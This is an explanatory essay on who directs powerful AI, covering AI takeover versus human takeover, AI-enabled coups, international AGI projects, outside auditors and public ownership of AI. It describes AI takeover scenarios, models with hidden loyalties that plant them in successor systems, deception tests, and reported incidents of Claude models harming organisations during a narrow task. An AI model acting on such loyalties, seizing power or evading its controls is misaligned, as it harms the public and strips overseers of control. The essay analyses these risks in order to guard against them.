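As developers get better at intent alignment, it matters more who gives the AI its instructions. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AGI would try to do whatever its operators want. People with a near-monopoly on such AI might therefore have power "far superior to that provided by any technology today".

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, turn this into a dilemma. They assume an AI strong enough to dominate humanity if it tried, as most arguments about AI takeover do. If misaligned, such an AI may dominate humanity for its own purposes, and if aligned with a person or group, it can do so for theirs. Someone who believes the first danger is real has good reason to believe the second is too, because both follow from the same assumption about the AI's strength.

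In theory, there are ways to avoid the dilemma. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the people whose goals an AI shares its alignment target. If the target includes everyone whose interests count morally, nobody outside it can become a victim. Alignment also comes in degrees, so developers might align an AI enough to prevent a takeover without making it easy to exploit.

It also matters whether the AI's goals change when its principal's goals do. An AI with static alignment keeps the goals its principal had at the start, so a usurper would struggle to steer it through a long plan, but it may become misaligned as people change their minds. An AI with dynamic alignment adopts its principal's new goals, which avoids that problem but gives whoever controls it lasting power.

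In practice, an inclusive target offers less protection than it seems to, because many alignment techniques work for any goal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer, and raters with bad aims could use the same procedure. Anthropic's researchers conceded in 2022 that their related method, in which an AI does the rating, makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can retrain it to serve a narrower group. Corrigibility has a similar drawback, because overseers can redirect an AI that accepts their corrections.

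Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how the two risks can combine. Suppose developers can choose how strictly the AI obeys, and at most one of the two catastrophes can happen, so we can add their probabilities.

| Obedience (all figures invented) | Chance of AI takeover | Chance of catastrophic misuse | Total risk | Total risk if checks on the principal cut misuse to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
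| Loose | 20% | 2% | 22% | 20.5% |
| Moderate | 8% | 6% | 14% | 9.5% |
| Tight | 3% | 16% | 19% | 7% |

Moving from loose to moderate obedience lowers the chance of AI takeover by 12 percentage points and raises the chance of misuse by 4, so the total risk falls. Moving from moderate to tight obedience lowers the chance of takeover by another 5 points but raises the chance of misuse by 10, so the total risk rises. Tight obedience becomes the safest choice when there are strong checks on the people instructing the AI. How obedient an AI should be therefore depends on how well others can restrain those people.

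Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest three kinds of work that could ease the trade-off. One is robustness research, which aims to keep an AI's behaviour stable on unusual inputs, including prompts that users write to get around its safeguards. Robustness makes an AI harder to misuse without giving operators a new way to set its goals. But if developers chose those goals badly, a perfectly robust AI would also be hard to redirect.

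AI control refers to safeguards intended to work even if the AI is misaligned. Developers could extend these safeguards to cover misuse by tracking who uses which systems and how.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung particularly emphasize governance. Governments could slow races between developers, require outside experts to assess models before release, clarify liability for harm and have compute suppliers verify their customers' identities. These measures should lower one risk, and there is no obvious reason they would raise the other. Releasing a model's weights publicly is harder to judge. It helps independent safety researchers and keeps a few people from holding all the powerful AI, but it also lets malicious users remove the safeguards.

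Their case rests on a few techniques, and they call the matter "necessarily speculative". They don't conclude that developers should give up on alignment, which may be worth having even if it makes misuse more likely. They want safety tests to cover misuse by an AI's own designers as well as its users. A test of how a model treats customers reveals little about what the company's leaders could make it do.

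### Human takeover compared with AI takeover

The totals in the table count both catastrophes as equally bad. If misuse were twice as bad, tight obedience would score 3 + 2 × 16, or 35, compared with 24 for loose obedience and 20 for moderate. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Forethought researcher Tom Davidson argues in six steps that a human takeover could be the worse of the two.

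1. People fall far short of their own moral standards. Evolution rewarded selfishness whenever people could get away with it, and much of what they learn during their lives does too.
2. Developers reward AI models for being kind and honest, and can monitor them far more closely than a society can monitor its members. Davidson thinks that today's models are already nicer than people and that later ones probably will be as well.
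3. The fair comparison is between an AI that would seize power and a human who would. If an AI did so, its training must have failed somewhere, which is evidence that its values are bad.
4. That evidence is only moderate. Developers might succeed in giving an AI good values but fail to make it corrigible, and it could then seize power in order to pursue aims that people broadly share.
5. A human who seized the world would probably be worse than the average person. Such people are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and some are vengeful or sadistic. Davidson thinks that an AI is less likely to be cruel for cruelty's sake.
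6. An AI capable of taking over would be extremely competent and so less likely to make an enormous mistake. A human ruler could avoid the same mistakes by taking an AI's advice.

He leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad. Forethought labels the piece a rough research note and has less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions.

The second step is doubtful because it extrapolates from models that had little power and were trained to please people. An AI that no longer answered to anyone might behave differently. Davidson has a related worry that future models will probably spend much more of their training on automated tasks, such as software projects, which reward results and hardly reward kindness. A model trained this way might run the world efficiently for some purpose that people consider almost worthless. The break-ins of 2026, in which Claude models harmed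 real organisations while pursuing a narrow task, fit this worry rather well.

Training can also produce goals that nobody intended and that people would find hard to describe. Davidson doubts that an AI's goals would be that alien, because he thinks people and AI systems naturally form many of the same concepts. But he accepts that an AI's values might change as it came to understand the world differently, and adds that human values could change too.

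Critics have a better argument when they point to extinction. Nearly every ruler in history has wanted something from other people, if only admiration or fear, so some people would survive a human takeover and the regime might eventually soften or fall. An AI with unusual goals might have no use for people, and extinction would be permanent. However, past rulers also depended on human soldiers and workers. A ruler whose soldiers, workers and companions were all AI might not care whether anyone else survived. On the other hand, a ruler who was already secure and extremely rich would have fewer reasons to mistreat people, a point Davidson counts against his own conclusion.

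So the ranking is still very uncertain, and it isn't a reason to welcome an AI takeover. The argument is a better reason not to treat a human takeover as the safe alternative. Developers who reduce the risk of AI takeover by making AI more obedient still have to ask how much they are raising the risk of human takeover.

### A committee in charge in the slowdown ending of AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shows how a small group might come to direct an aligned superintelligence without anyone planning a coup. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads the world in AI. A whistleblower reveals evidence that OpenBrain's best model is deceiving the company, and a committee of executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

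OpenBrain returns to weaker models whose reasoning people can read, makes them trustworthy, and builds up again to superintelligence by April 2028. Meanwhile the President uses emergency powers to shut down the projects of the five leading American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules. Members can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI, so none of them can secretly ask it for help against the others.

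These rules mainly protect the members from one another. The public's protection depends on the members' disagreements and whatever principles they have. Before the 2028 election, the members agree to give both major parties the same access to AI advice, partly out of idealism and partly because someone might otherwise tell the press. When voters ask the Vice President who controls the AI, he vaguely describes the committee as a group of experts. His opponent wants to put Congress in charge, but the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow.

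By 2029 a basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty even in developing countries, and many diseases have cures. Wealth inequality still soars. People with the right investments become billionaires or trillionaires, and even they rank below the few who control the AI. Other countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control. This scenario is close to the top right cell of the grid of who directs and who gains, where a small group directs and nearly everyone gains.

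AI 2027 leaves open whether the arrangement lasts. Once people understand how much power the committee has, they are likely to demand that it hand control to democratic institutions. The members could agree, or they could use the AI to subvert democracy, which would probably let them keep power indefinitely. A divided committee is more likely to give up control, because neither side can count on the support of all the AI. Control might then pass to Congress, which is larger and so more likely to include people who care about outsiders.

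The shorter summary of AI 2027 calls this ending a "committee takeover" in which the committee happens to use its power in ways largely good for the world. AI 2027 presents the ending as a forecast, does not recommend many of the choices in it, and describes its technical assumptions as optimistic. Even with those assumptions, the good result depends on the character of ten to twenty people, almost none of whom were elected to direct an AI.

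### International projects modelled on CERN and Intelsat

Several governments could instead develop the most capable AI together, so that no single country's leaders direct it. One model is CERN, the European physics laboratory. According to the think tank Chatham House, CERN was founded in 1954, is funded by 23 member states, and provides equipment for basic science that would otherwise be prohibitively expensive.

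The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) adapted this model for Europe in *Building CERN for AI* (2025). The first members would be European Union and European Economic Area states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Their political representatives would form a board with final control. Companies could advise but would have no executive role. CFG chose politicians over scientists because AI is already political, and it feared that a board that merely looked neutral would invite hidden influence. The institution's own managers would make the daily decisions, partly to keep governments from steering money to their own industries. CFG estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years.

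Voters could hold the board responsible only indirectly, through the governments that send representatives to it. A European project would also be one developer among several, so it could give Europeans a say over their own advanced AI but not over American and Chinese systems. Martinet and colleagues propose a wider partnership of middle-sized economies, and note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They think the partners could produce a leading model within a few years by combining their compute, although keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment.

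Proposals that include the United States have to offer it enough control to make joining worthwhile. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, did this. When the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries set up the organisation in 1964, they based votes on telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. The rules guaranteed that it would always have at least 50.5%.

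However, fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed at least some European support. For certain decisions the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, which kept the Europeans from blocking them permanently. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously. American dominance was temporary, since a new agreement capped the country's votes at 40% from 1973.

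Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the idea to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because they already share intelligence or play an essential role in the chip industry. They would ban training leading models outside the project. Voting power would depend on ownership share.

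| Owner | Share of the project | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries that agree not to train leading models themselves | 10%, half split equally and half by population | Only if they join as members |
| Countries, companies and individuals that buy in | 23% | Countries only |

The United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five of its eight partners. The founders' agreement is the main limit on the United States, because shares that companies buy carry no votes. If companies bought the entire 23% and the remaining shares all voted, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 votes, just over the two-thirds needed.

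Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than any one of them, since the typical leader of a democracy doesn't want to be a dictator. If, to take an invented example, each of the nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting to be one, the chance that at least five did would be about one in 1,100. The true figure would be higher because real leaders influence one another. The protection also covers only the major decisions, since one country's government has a majority by itself on everything else.

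The design also has to stop the United States, which would host half the data centres, from taking over the project once it succeeds. The other half would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founders would have access to switches that shut down the machines. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could use the weights. Intelsat needed no such safeguards because seizing a satellite network would have given a country only a telephone system, while seizing a superintelligence might give it lasting dominance.

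Forethought admits that the proposal is unjust to people outside the founding countries, who make up most of the world's population. It judges the proposal more feasible than a project under the United Nations, where the Security Council could deadlock, but also less legitimate and less likely to include China. Compared with regulated private companies, the project would face less pressure to race but would concentrate more power. Compared with a purely American project, it would better restrain any one country but might be slower, and its secrets would be harder to protect. Forethought only tentatively prefers it and expects many of the details to be wrong.

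### Disputes over control in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and the American government fought over which of them could set limits on the military's use of Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic supplied Claude to the military under contracts that ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept similar terms, but it refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

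A federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one on 25 September. It found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continuing to use Claude in its information systems was a national-security risk.

Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company argues that the ruling conflicts with a California court's decision on a parallel designation and gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

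Each side had a fair claim to direct the AI. Voters can replace a president, who can replace a Secretary of War, but they cannot replace Amodei. A military that needs a supplier's permission also has, in effect, two commanders. But "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does, and AI can make new kinds of surveillance practical before legislators have considered them. A supplier's refusal may then be the only obstacle, and the government can look for another supplier that accepts its terms.

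In their public statements, national leaders have mostly avoided the question of who should give AI its instructions, though human control was a theme of the statements on AI from the November 2026 talks between Presidents Trump and Xi, and of Britain's proposal for an international "Manchester Compact".

A promise of human control rules out an AI takeover but doesn't specify which humans will be in control. A dictator who personally commanded every AI in the country would satisfy the promise, and so would OpenBrain's committee or a parliament. Independent checks and public disclosure could do more than the promise to restrain whoever instructs the AI, as long as the people doing the checking didn't answer to that same person or group.

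## Keeping those in control from seizing power

Rulers have so far needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers have to fire or stand aside, officials have to collect taxes, and workers have to keep the power stations running. A general who plans a coup must win over enough officers and hope that none of them reveals the plan. A president who defies a court needs police who will defy it too. Any of these people can refuse, resign, strike or warn the public.

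In mature democracies this check is strong enough that armies rarely attempt coups. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The expectation matters as much as the loyalty, because an officer who thinks everyone else will refuse has little reason to join a plot. AI that does the work of soldiers, officials and workers removes both. Its developer can train it to obey one person, and workers can't exert pressure by striking if their employer no longer needs them.

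Machines would not have to replace all of an army's soldiers to make a coup possible. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening. A country could therefore be in danger once machines made up a small part of its army, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to transform the economy.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

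Forethought's April 2025 report considers AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills most useful for taking power, such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyber offence. No system could do this at the time. The report names three ways such AI would make coups easier.

One risk is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, since armies and governments would face pressure to buy AI that follows the law, but it worries that ordinary decisions could still allow it. In one of its examples, an army facing a hostile power rushes to buy robot soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey presidential orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will obey an illegal order, even if nobody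 was planning a coup when the army bought them.

Another risk is hidden loyalty, where an AI appears to serve its institution but secretly works for someone else, most probably an executive at the company that built it. Such a loyalty could spread because developers use AI to build AI. An executive whose AI staff obeyed every order could have them make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Even if an army carefully inspected an AI before buying it, that AI might have been built by a system compromised years earlier.

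In 2025 researchers could already train models to hide their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Inserting it into a prominent model would also have taken a lot of technical work. Colleagues would probably have noticed that work, but automating AI research removes those colleagues. Detection may improve as fast as concealment, but that won't help auditors who have weaker AI than the developer or cannot see the training data.

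The last is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. If every faction had equally good AI, they could keep one another in check. Forethought expects fewer companies to have access as costs rise, a leader uses AI to pull further ahead, or a government merges the projects. It also expects fewer people within each company to have access. Security rules would keep the strongest models from most employees, while a chief executive could demand unmonitored use for productivity and a head of state could demand it for national security.

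These three dangers reinforce one another. Forethought describes a fictional scenario in which the American government merges all advanced AI development into one project led by Dr Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse his work, he has this AI make all later systems secretly loyal to him, and no outside body has good enough AI to detect the hidden loyalty. The armed forces deploy those systems. When the President moves towards war, Reeves uses the army's robots to take over, apparently believing that he will govern better.

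### Routes to power and who might take them

Forethought thinks the people most likely to try to seize power are the leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials. It describes four routes that use military AI and a fifth that does not need it.

| Route | Who is best placed to take it | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Giving orders to military AI that puts one person above the law | A head of state or senior officer | The army deploys autonomous systems under a flawed chain of command |
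| Calling on a hidden loyalty | The leader of an AI project | The army buys AI that descends from compromised systems |
| Taking over military AI by hacking | Whoever has far better cyber capabilities than the state | The army deploys autonomous systems widely |
| Building a separate force in secret | Someone with exclusive access to AI that can design and make weapons | Automated research and production, with no need for the army to use AI |
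| An ordinary coup, or the gradual removal of checks on an elected leader | A head of state | The leader gets much better strategic and legal advice than opponents do |

The secret force seems the least plausible. AI could replace the workers who might have reported it, but factories and shipments are hard to hide from a government looking for them. Gradually removing checks on power needs the least new technology, and elected leaders in several countries have done it without AI.

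Heads of state and company executives have different advantages in seizing power. A president has a lawful claim to command the army but usually depends on others for the technology, while an executive controls the technology but has no lawful claim to command anyone outside the company. A safeguard against one can therefore help the other. For example, if a government takes over the leading AI company, the company's executives become less dangerous but the head of state becomes more dangerous.

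### How experts rated power centralisation

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks from AI. The study ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise, dividing probability among five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

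The experts did this once assuming that governments and organisations would take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones. These are the results for four of the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
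| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Races between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

The severity scores are too close for the ranking to mean much, and the 95% confidence interval for the 18% figure runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. The drop between the last two columns is more informative. Practical measures reduced the danger from races by about ten percentage points, but reduced the danger from power centralisation, which started higher, by only seven. One participant explained that the developers of AI are often "best positioned to capture its benefits", so their advantage reinforces itself. Of all the experts, 23.5% put power centralisation among the three risks that worried them most, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

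The 18% estimate covers more than coups. The definition of power centralisation given to the experts also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so a few firms growing enormously rich could count even if no one broke a law. The threshold of a $100 billion loss is also far easier to reach than permanent dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

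### Five safeguards and the signs that they have failed

Most of Forethought's proposed safeguards are meant to restore some of the checks that soldiers and officials used to provide. Each needs an enforcer who does not answer to the person it restrains.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | Who has to enforce it | How its failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules for how models may be used | AI that openly puts a leader above the law | Developers, the officials who buy AI, legislators and courts | Models behave differently from the rules, or a leader gets an unexplained exemption |
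| Audits for hidden loyalties | AI that secretly serves an executive, official or foreign power | Auditors whom the developer cannot dismiss | The developer withholds training data or cannot explain changes to a model, though there may be no sign at all |
| Several independent suppliers for government | Control of the whole army or civil service through one company | Procurement officials, and legislators who approve budgets | One supplier's share keeps growing, or rival products turn out to share a model |
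| Access shared among rival bodies | A monopoly on the best advice, research and cyber defence | Developers, under a legal duty | Legislators, courts or watchdogs get weaker models, or get them late |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | The use of machines in place of people who might refuse | Developers who train it, and independent testers | An updated model carries out test orders that the earlier version refused |

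Forethought wants developers to publish rules that require AI to follow the law and require AI used for research to refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert a hidden loyalty into a model. Governments would add their own rules, including one that nobody may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Publishing the rules lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its developer promised. But a supplier needs enough bargaining power to uphold a rule in a contract. When Anthropic kept its limits on military use, the Pentagon ordered its products removed. A law binding every supplier would be harder for one official to set aside.

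An audit for hidden loyalties has to cover the model, its training data and the code used to train it. A clean result is poor evidence if the auditors' tools are weaker than the developer's, so it also helps to control who can alter a model. Forethought wants security strong enough to stop even a company's senior executives from making unauthorised changes or using models without safeguards. Employees can't easily enforce such a rule against their boss. A board might be able to enforce it if it could see the records and its members did not owe their seats to the chief executive.

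Buying AI from several suppliers limits the damage that one disloyal system can do, since the others could resist it. But it also makes it easier for a government to drop a company whose limits it dislikes, which is another reason for rules that bind every supplier. The suppliers also have to be independent in more than ownership, because if they all used the same model to write their software, a hidden loyalty in that model could reach every product.

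Sharing access to advanced AI with legislators, courts, watchdogs and other developers would give a leader's opponents advice as good as the leader's, and give auditors equally good tools. Forethought also wants companies to report what their unreleased models can do and how they use their compute, since an executive secretly using AI to plot a takeover would need a lot of compute.

These measures have to be in place before AI can substantially help with a coup, because a leader who already commands a loyal AI workforce has much less reason to accept limits on it.

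### Law-following AI and rulers who change the law

O'Keefe, who also worked on the Windfall Clause, and several colleagues have proposed "law-following AI", which serves its principal loyally but refuses to break the law. They think this matters most in government. The AI's developer doesn't have to decide what is good, because the law already forbids things such as murder and detaining opponents without legal authority.

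But a ruler can change the law. In 1933 the German government used an emergency decree to arrest Communist members of parliament. Weeks later the remaining members gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without them. An AI that checked only whether each order had a legal basis might have carried out every step.

Changing the law is still harder than giving an order. In most democracies it takes time, happens in public and needs the votes of legislators and the acceptance of judges, so a ruler again depends on people who can refuse. Someone who wants to seize power quickly will usually have to break the law before they can rewrite it. Forethought similarly accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that a leader cannot remove all of them alone and that some leaders would consider a coup only if they saw an easy opportunity. Leaders who don't yet know who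 will have the strongest AI also have a selfish reason to support safeguards, because a rival might be the one who uses it.

This reply works well against a sudden coup but less well against a popular leader who removes checks one at a time by legal means, or in a constitutional crisis where a president and a court each claim the law is on their side. Forethought wants military AI to refuse some orders even when a commander insists they are legal. But then the AI has to interpret the constitution, and a leader with good AI advice could write very persuasive justifications. Whoever trains the AI also decides how it interprets the law. A legislature could reduce that power by publishing test cases in advance, such as an order to close a polling station or ignore a supreme court ruling, and requiring any supplier to show how its AI responds.

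### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, auditors began to get some of the access they would need. AI companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a team from METR employee-like access on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with tools similar to those of its own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but the company can require redactions within certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

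The first test of these terms came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. This matters for exclusive access because a company that speeds up its own research could leave its rivals behind. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

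A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic has a fair reason, since publishing its methods might speed up a dangerous race, but the elected politicians who asked still have to trust METR's findings.

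OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The company can redact confidential information and request delays to publication.

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI deceives its developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are examining whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.
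- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It may tell the public if redactions affected its conclusions, and its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

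*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rule on staff conversations in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that the assessors have narrow assignments, only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with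 the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

Having assessors inside a company is still better than testing a finished model. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst problems can arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. A hidden loyalty would probably also begin during this period.

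But the published assignments at OpenAI are about models that work against their developer. A model that secretly served the chief executive might pass such tests, because it would be doing what the most powerful person at the company wanted. Assessors who read training data might find evidence of this by chance, but none of the four has been publicly assigned to look for it. The assessors are also in a weaker position than the resident bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares METR's staff, because bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while the assessors are there at the companies' invitation. METR at least avoids financial dependence, as it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators.

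### Spreading powerful AI or restricting it

Sharing access to AI prevents a monopoly but also gives more people the chance to misuse it. The aims of preventing monopoly and preventing misuse conflicted in 2026, when Anthropic judged its first Claude Mythos model too dangerous for public release. The model could find and exploit flaws in software by itself. Anthropic limited access to its own staff, a few customers and the members of Project Glasswing, who would use the model for cyber defence. Project Glasswing's members included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase.

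The case for the restriction is that without it, attackers and defenders would have received the model on the same day, and software takes longer to repair than to attack. Glasswing gave the people who run important systems time to fix them. Those fixes also make a coup harder, since hacking is one way to seize power. Glasswing also builds working relationships between AI companies and infrastructure operators that could be useful in an emergency.

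But a private company was deciding whose systems deserved protection and whom to trust with a dangerous capability, with no agreed criteria and no democratic vote. A country whose banks and power grid were not on the list had to wait, and its government might reasonably feel that it no longer controlled its own defences. The arrangement also gives anyone planning a coup a reason to pressure, infiltrate or take over the office that decides who gets access.

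Anthropic's later pairing of Fable 5.2 with the less restricted Mythos 5.2 suggests a partial compromise, in which a developer releases most of a model's abilities widely and holds back the most dangerous ones. However, the abilities held back would include cyber offence, which would help with a coup. Ordinary users could get excellent help with their work and still be at a disadvantage against the few people with the less restricted version.

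Forethought proposes sharing the strongest capabilities with several independent bodies, but not with everyone. A made-up example shows why a small group might be enough. Suppose each body with access has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking or misusing the AI, and a 50% chance of stopping a plot by any of the others. If only one body has access, the yearly chance of a leak or misuse is 0.5%, but nobody can stop that body from seizing power. With five bodies, the yearly chance of a leak or misuse rises to about 2.5%, but a plot by one of them gets past the other four one time in sixteen. With a thousand bodies, a plot would almost certainly fail, but the yearly chance of a leak or misuse is about 99%.

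The calculation assumes that the five bodies are independent. A legislature, a court, an army, a watchdog and a rival company would be independent if each had its own copy of the AI and its own staff who understood it. If one executive could cut off all their access, they could do little to stop that executive.

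## Sharing income and ownership within a country

A country could prevent anyone from using AI to seize power and still let nearly all the income from AI go to a few shareholders. Most people live mainly on wages, and a small minority own most shares, so if AI does more of the work, money that employers used to pay their staff goes to the owners instead. A government can act before this happens by spreading the ownership of AI companies. Companies can promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Or the government can wait until the profits arrive, then tax them and pay the money out. Waiting lets the government see who has gained and lost, but it also gives the winners time to become rich enough to resist the tax.

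### American proposals for public ownership

A public wealth fund is a publicly owned pool of shares or other assets whose returns go to citizens or public spending. A regular payment from the fund to every citizen is called a citizen's dividend. Alaska pays one from its oil wealth, and *AI 2040: Plan A* includes one for AI. In 2026 a left-wing senator, a Republican president and two leading AI companies all favoured some kind of public stake in AI, though they had very different versions in mind.

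OpenAI published its version on 6 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The company described the ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "intentionally early and exploratory". One idea, quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, is a fund that gives every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. It would invest in companies that use AI as well as those that make it. This matters because the profits may go to, say, an insurer that replaces its clerks rather than to the laboratory that sold it the model. OpenAI did not say where the money would come from, only that policymakers and companies should work it out together. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* criticises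 "vague mechanisms".

By July, OpenAI had proposed giving the US government 5% of the company without asking for cash in return, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The talks were still very preliminary. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) mentions another possibility, putting shares in Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025.

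If people own shares individually through personal accounts, a later government would find it hard to take them back, but people can sell them. When Russia privatised its industry in the 1990s, every citizen could claim a voucher, and many sold theirs cheaply to the investors who ended up owning the companies. A common fund avoids this problem, but whoever runs the fund controls the shares.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a far larger share. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, the tax would apply to companies whose gross receipts from AI exceed $200 million, and the bill counts data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as AI. A company with other businesses would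 have 90 days to split off its AI business, with no shared directors and no shares or loans linking the two parts. The public would then own half of the AI business and no part of the other businesses.

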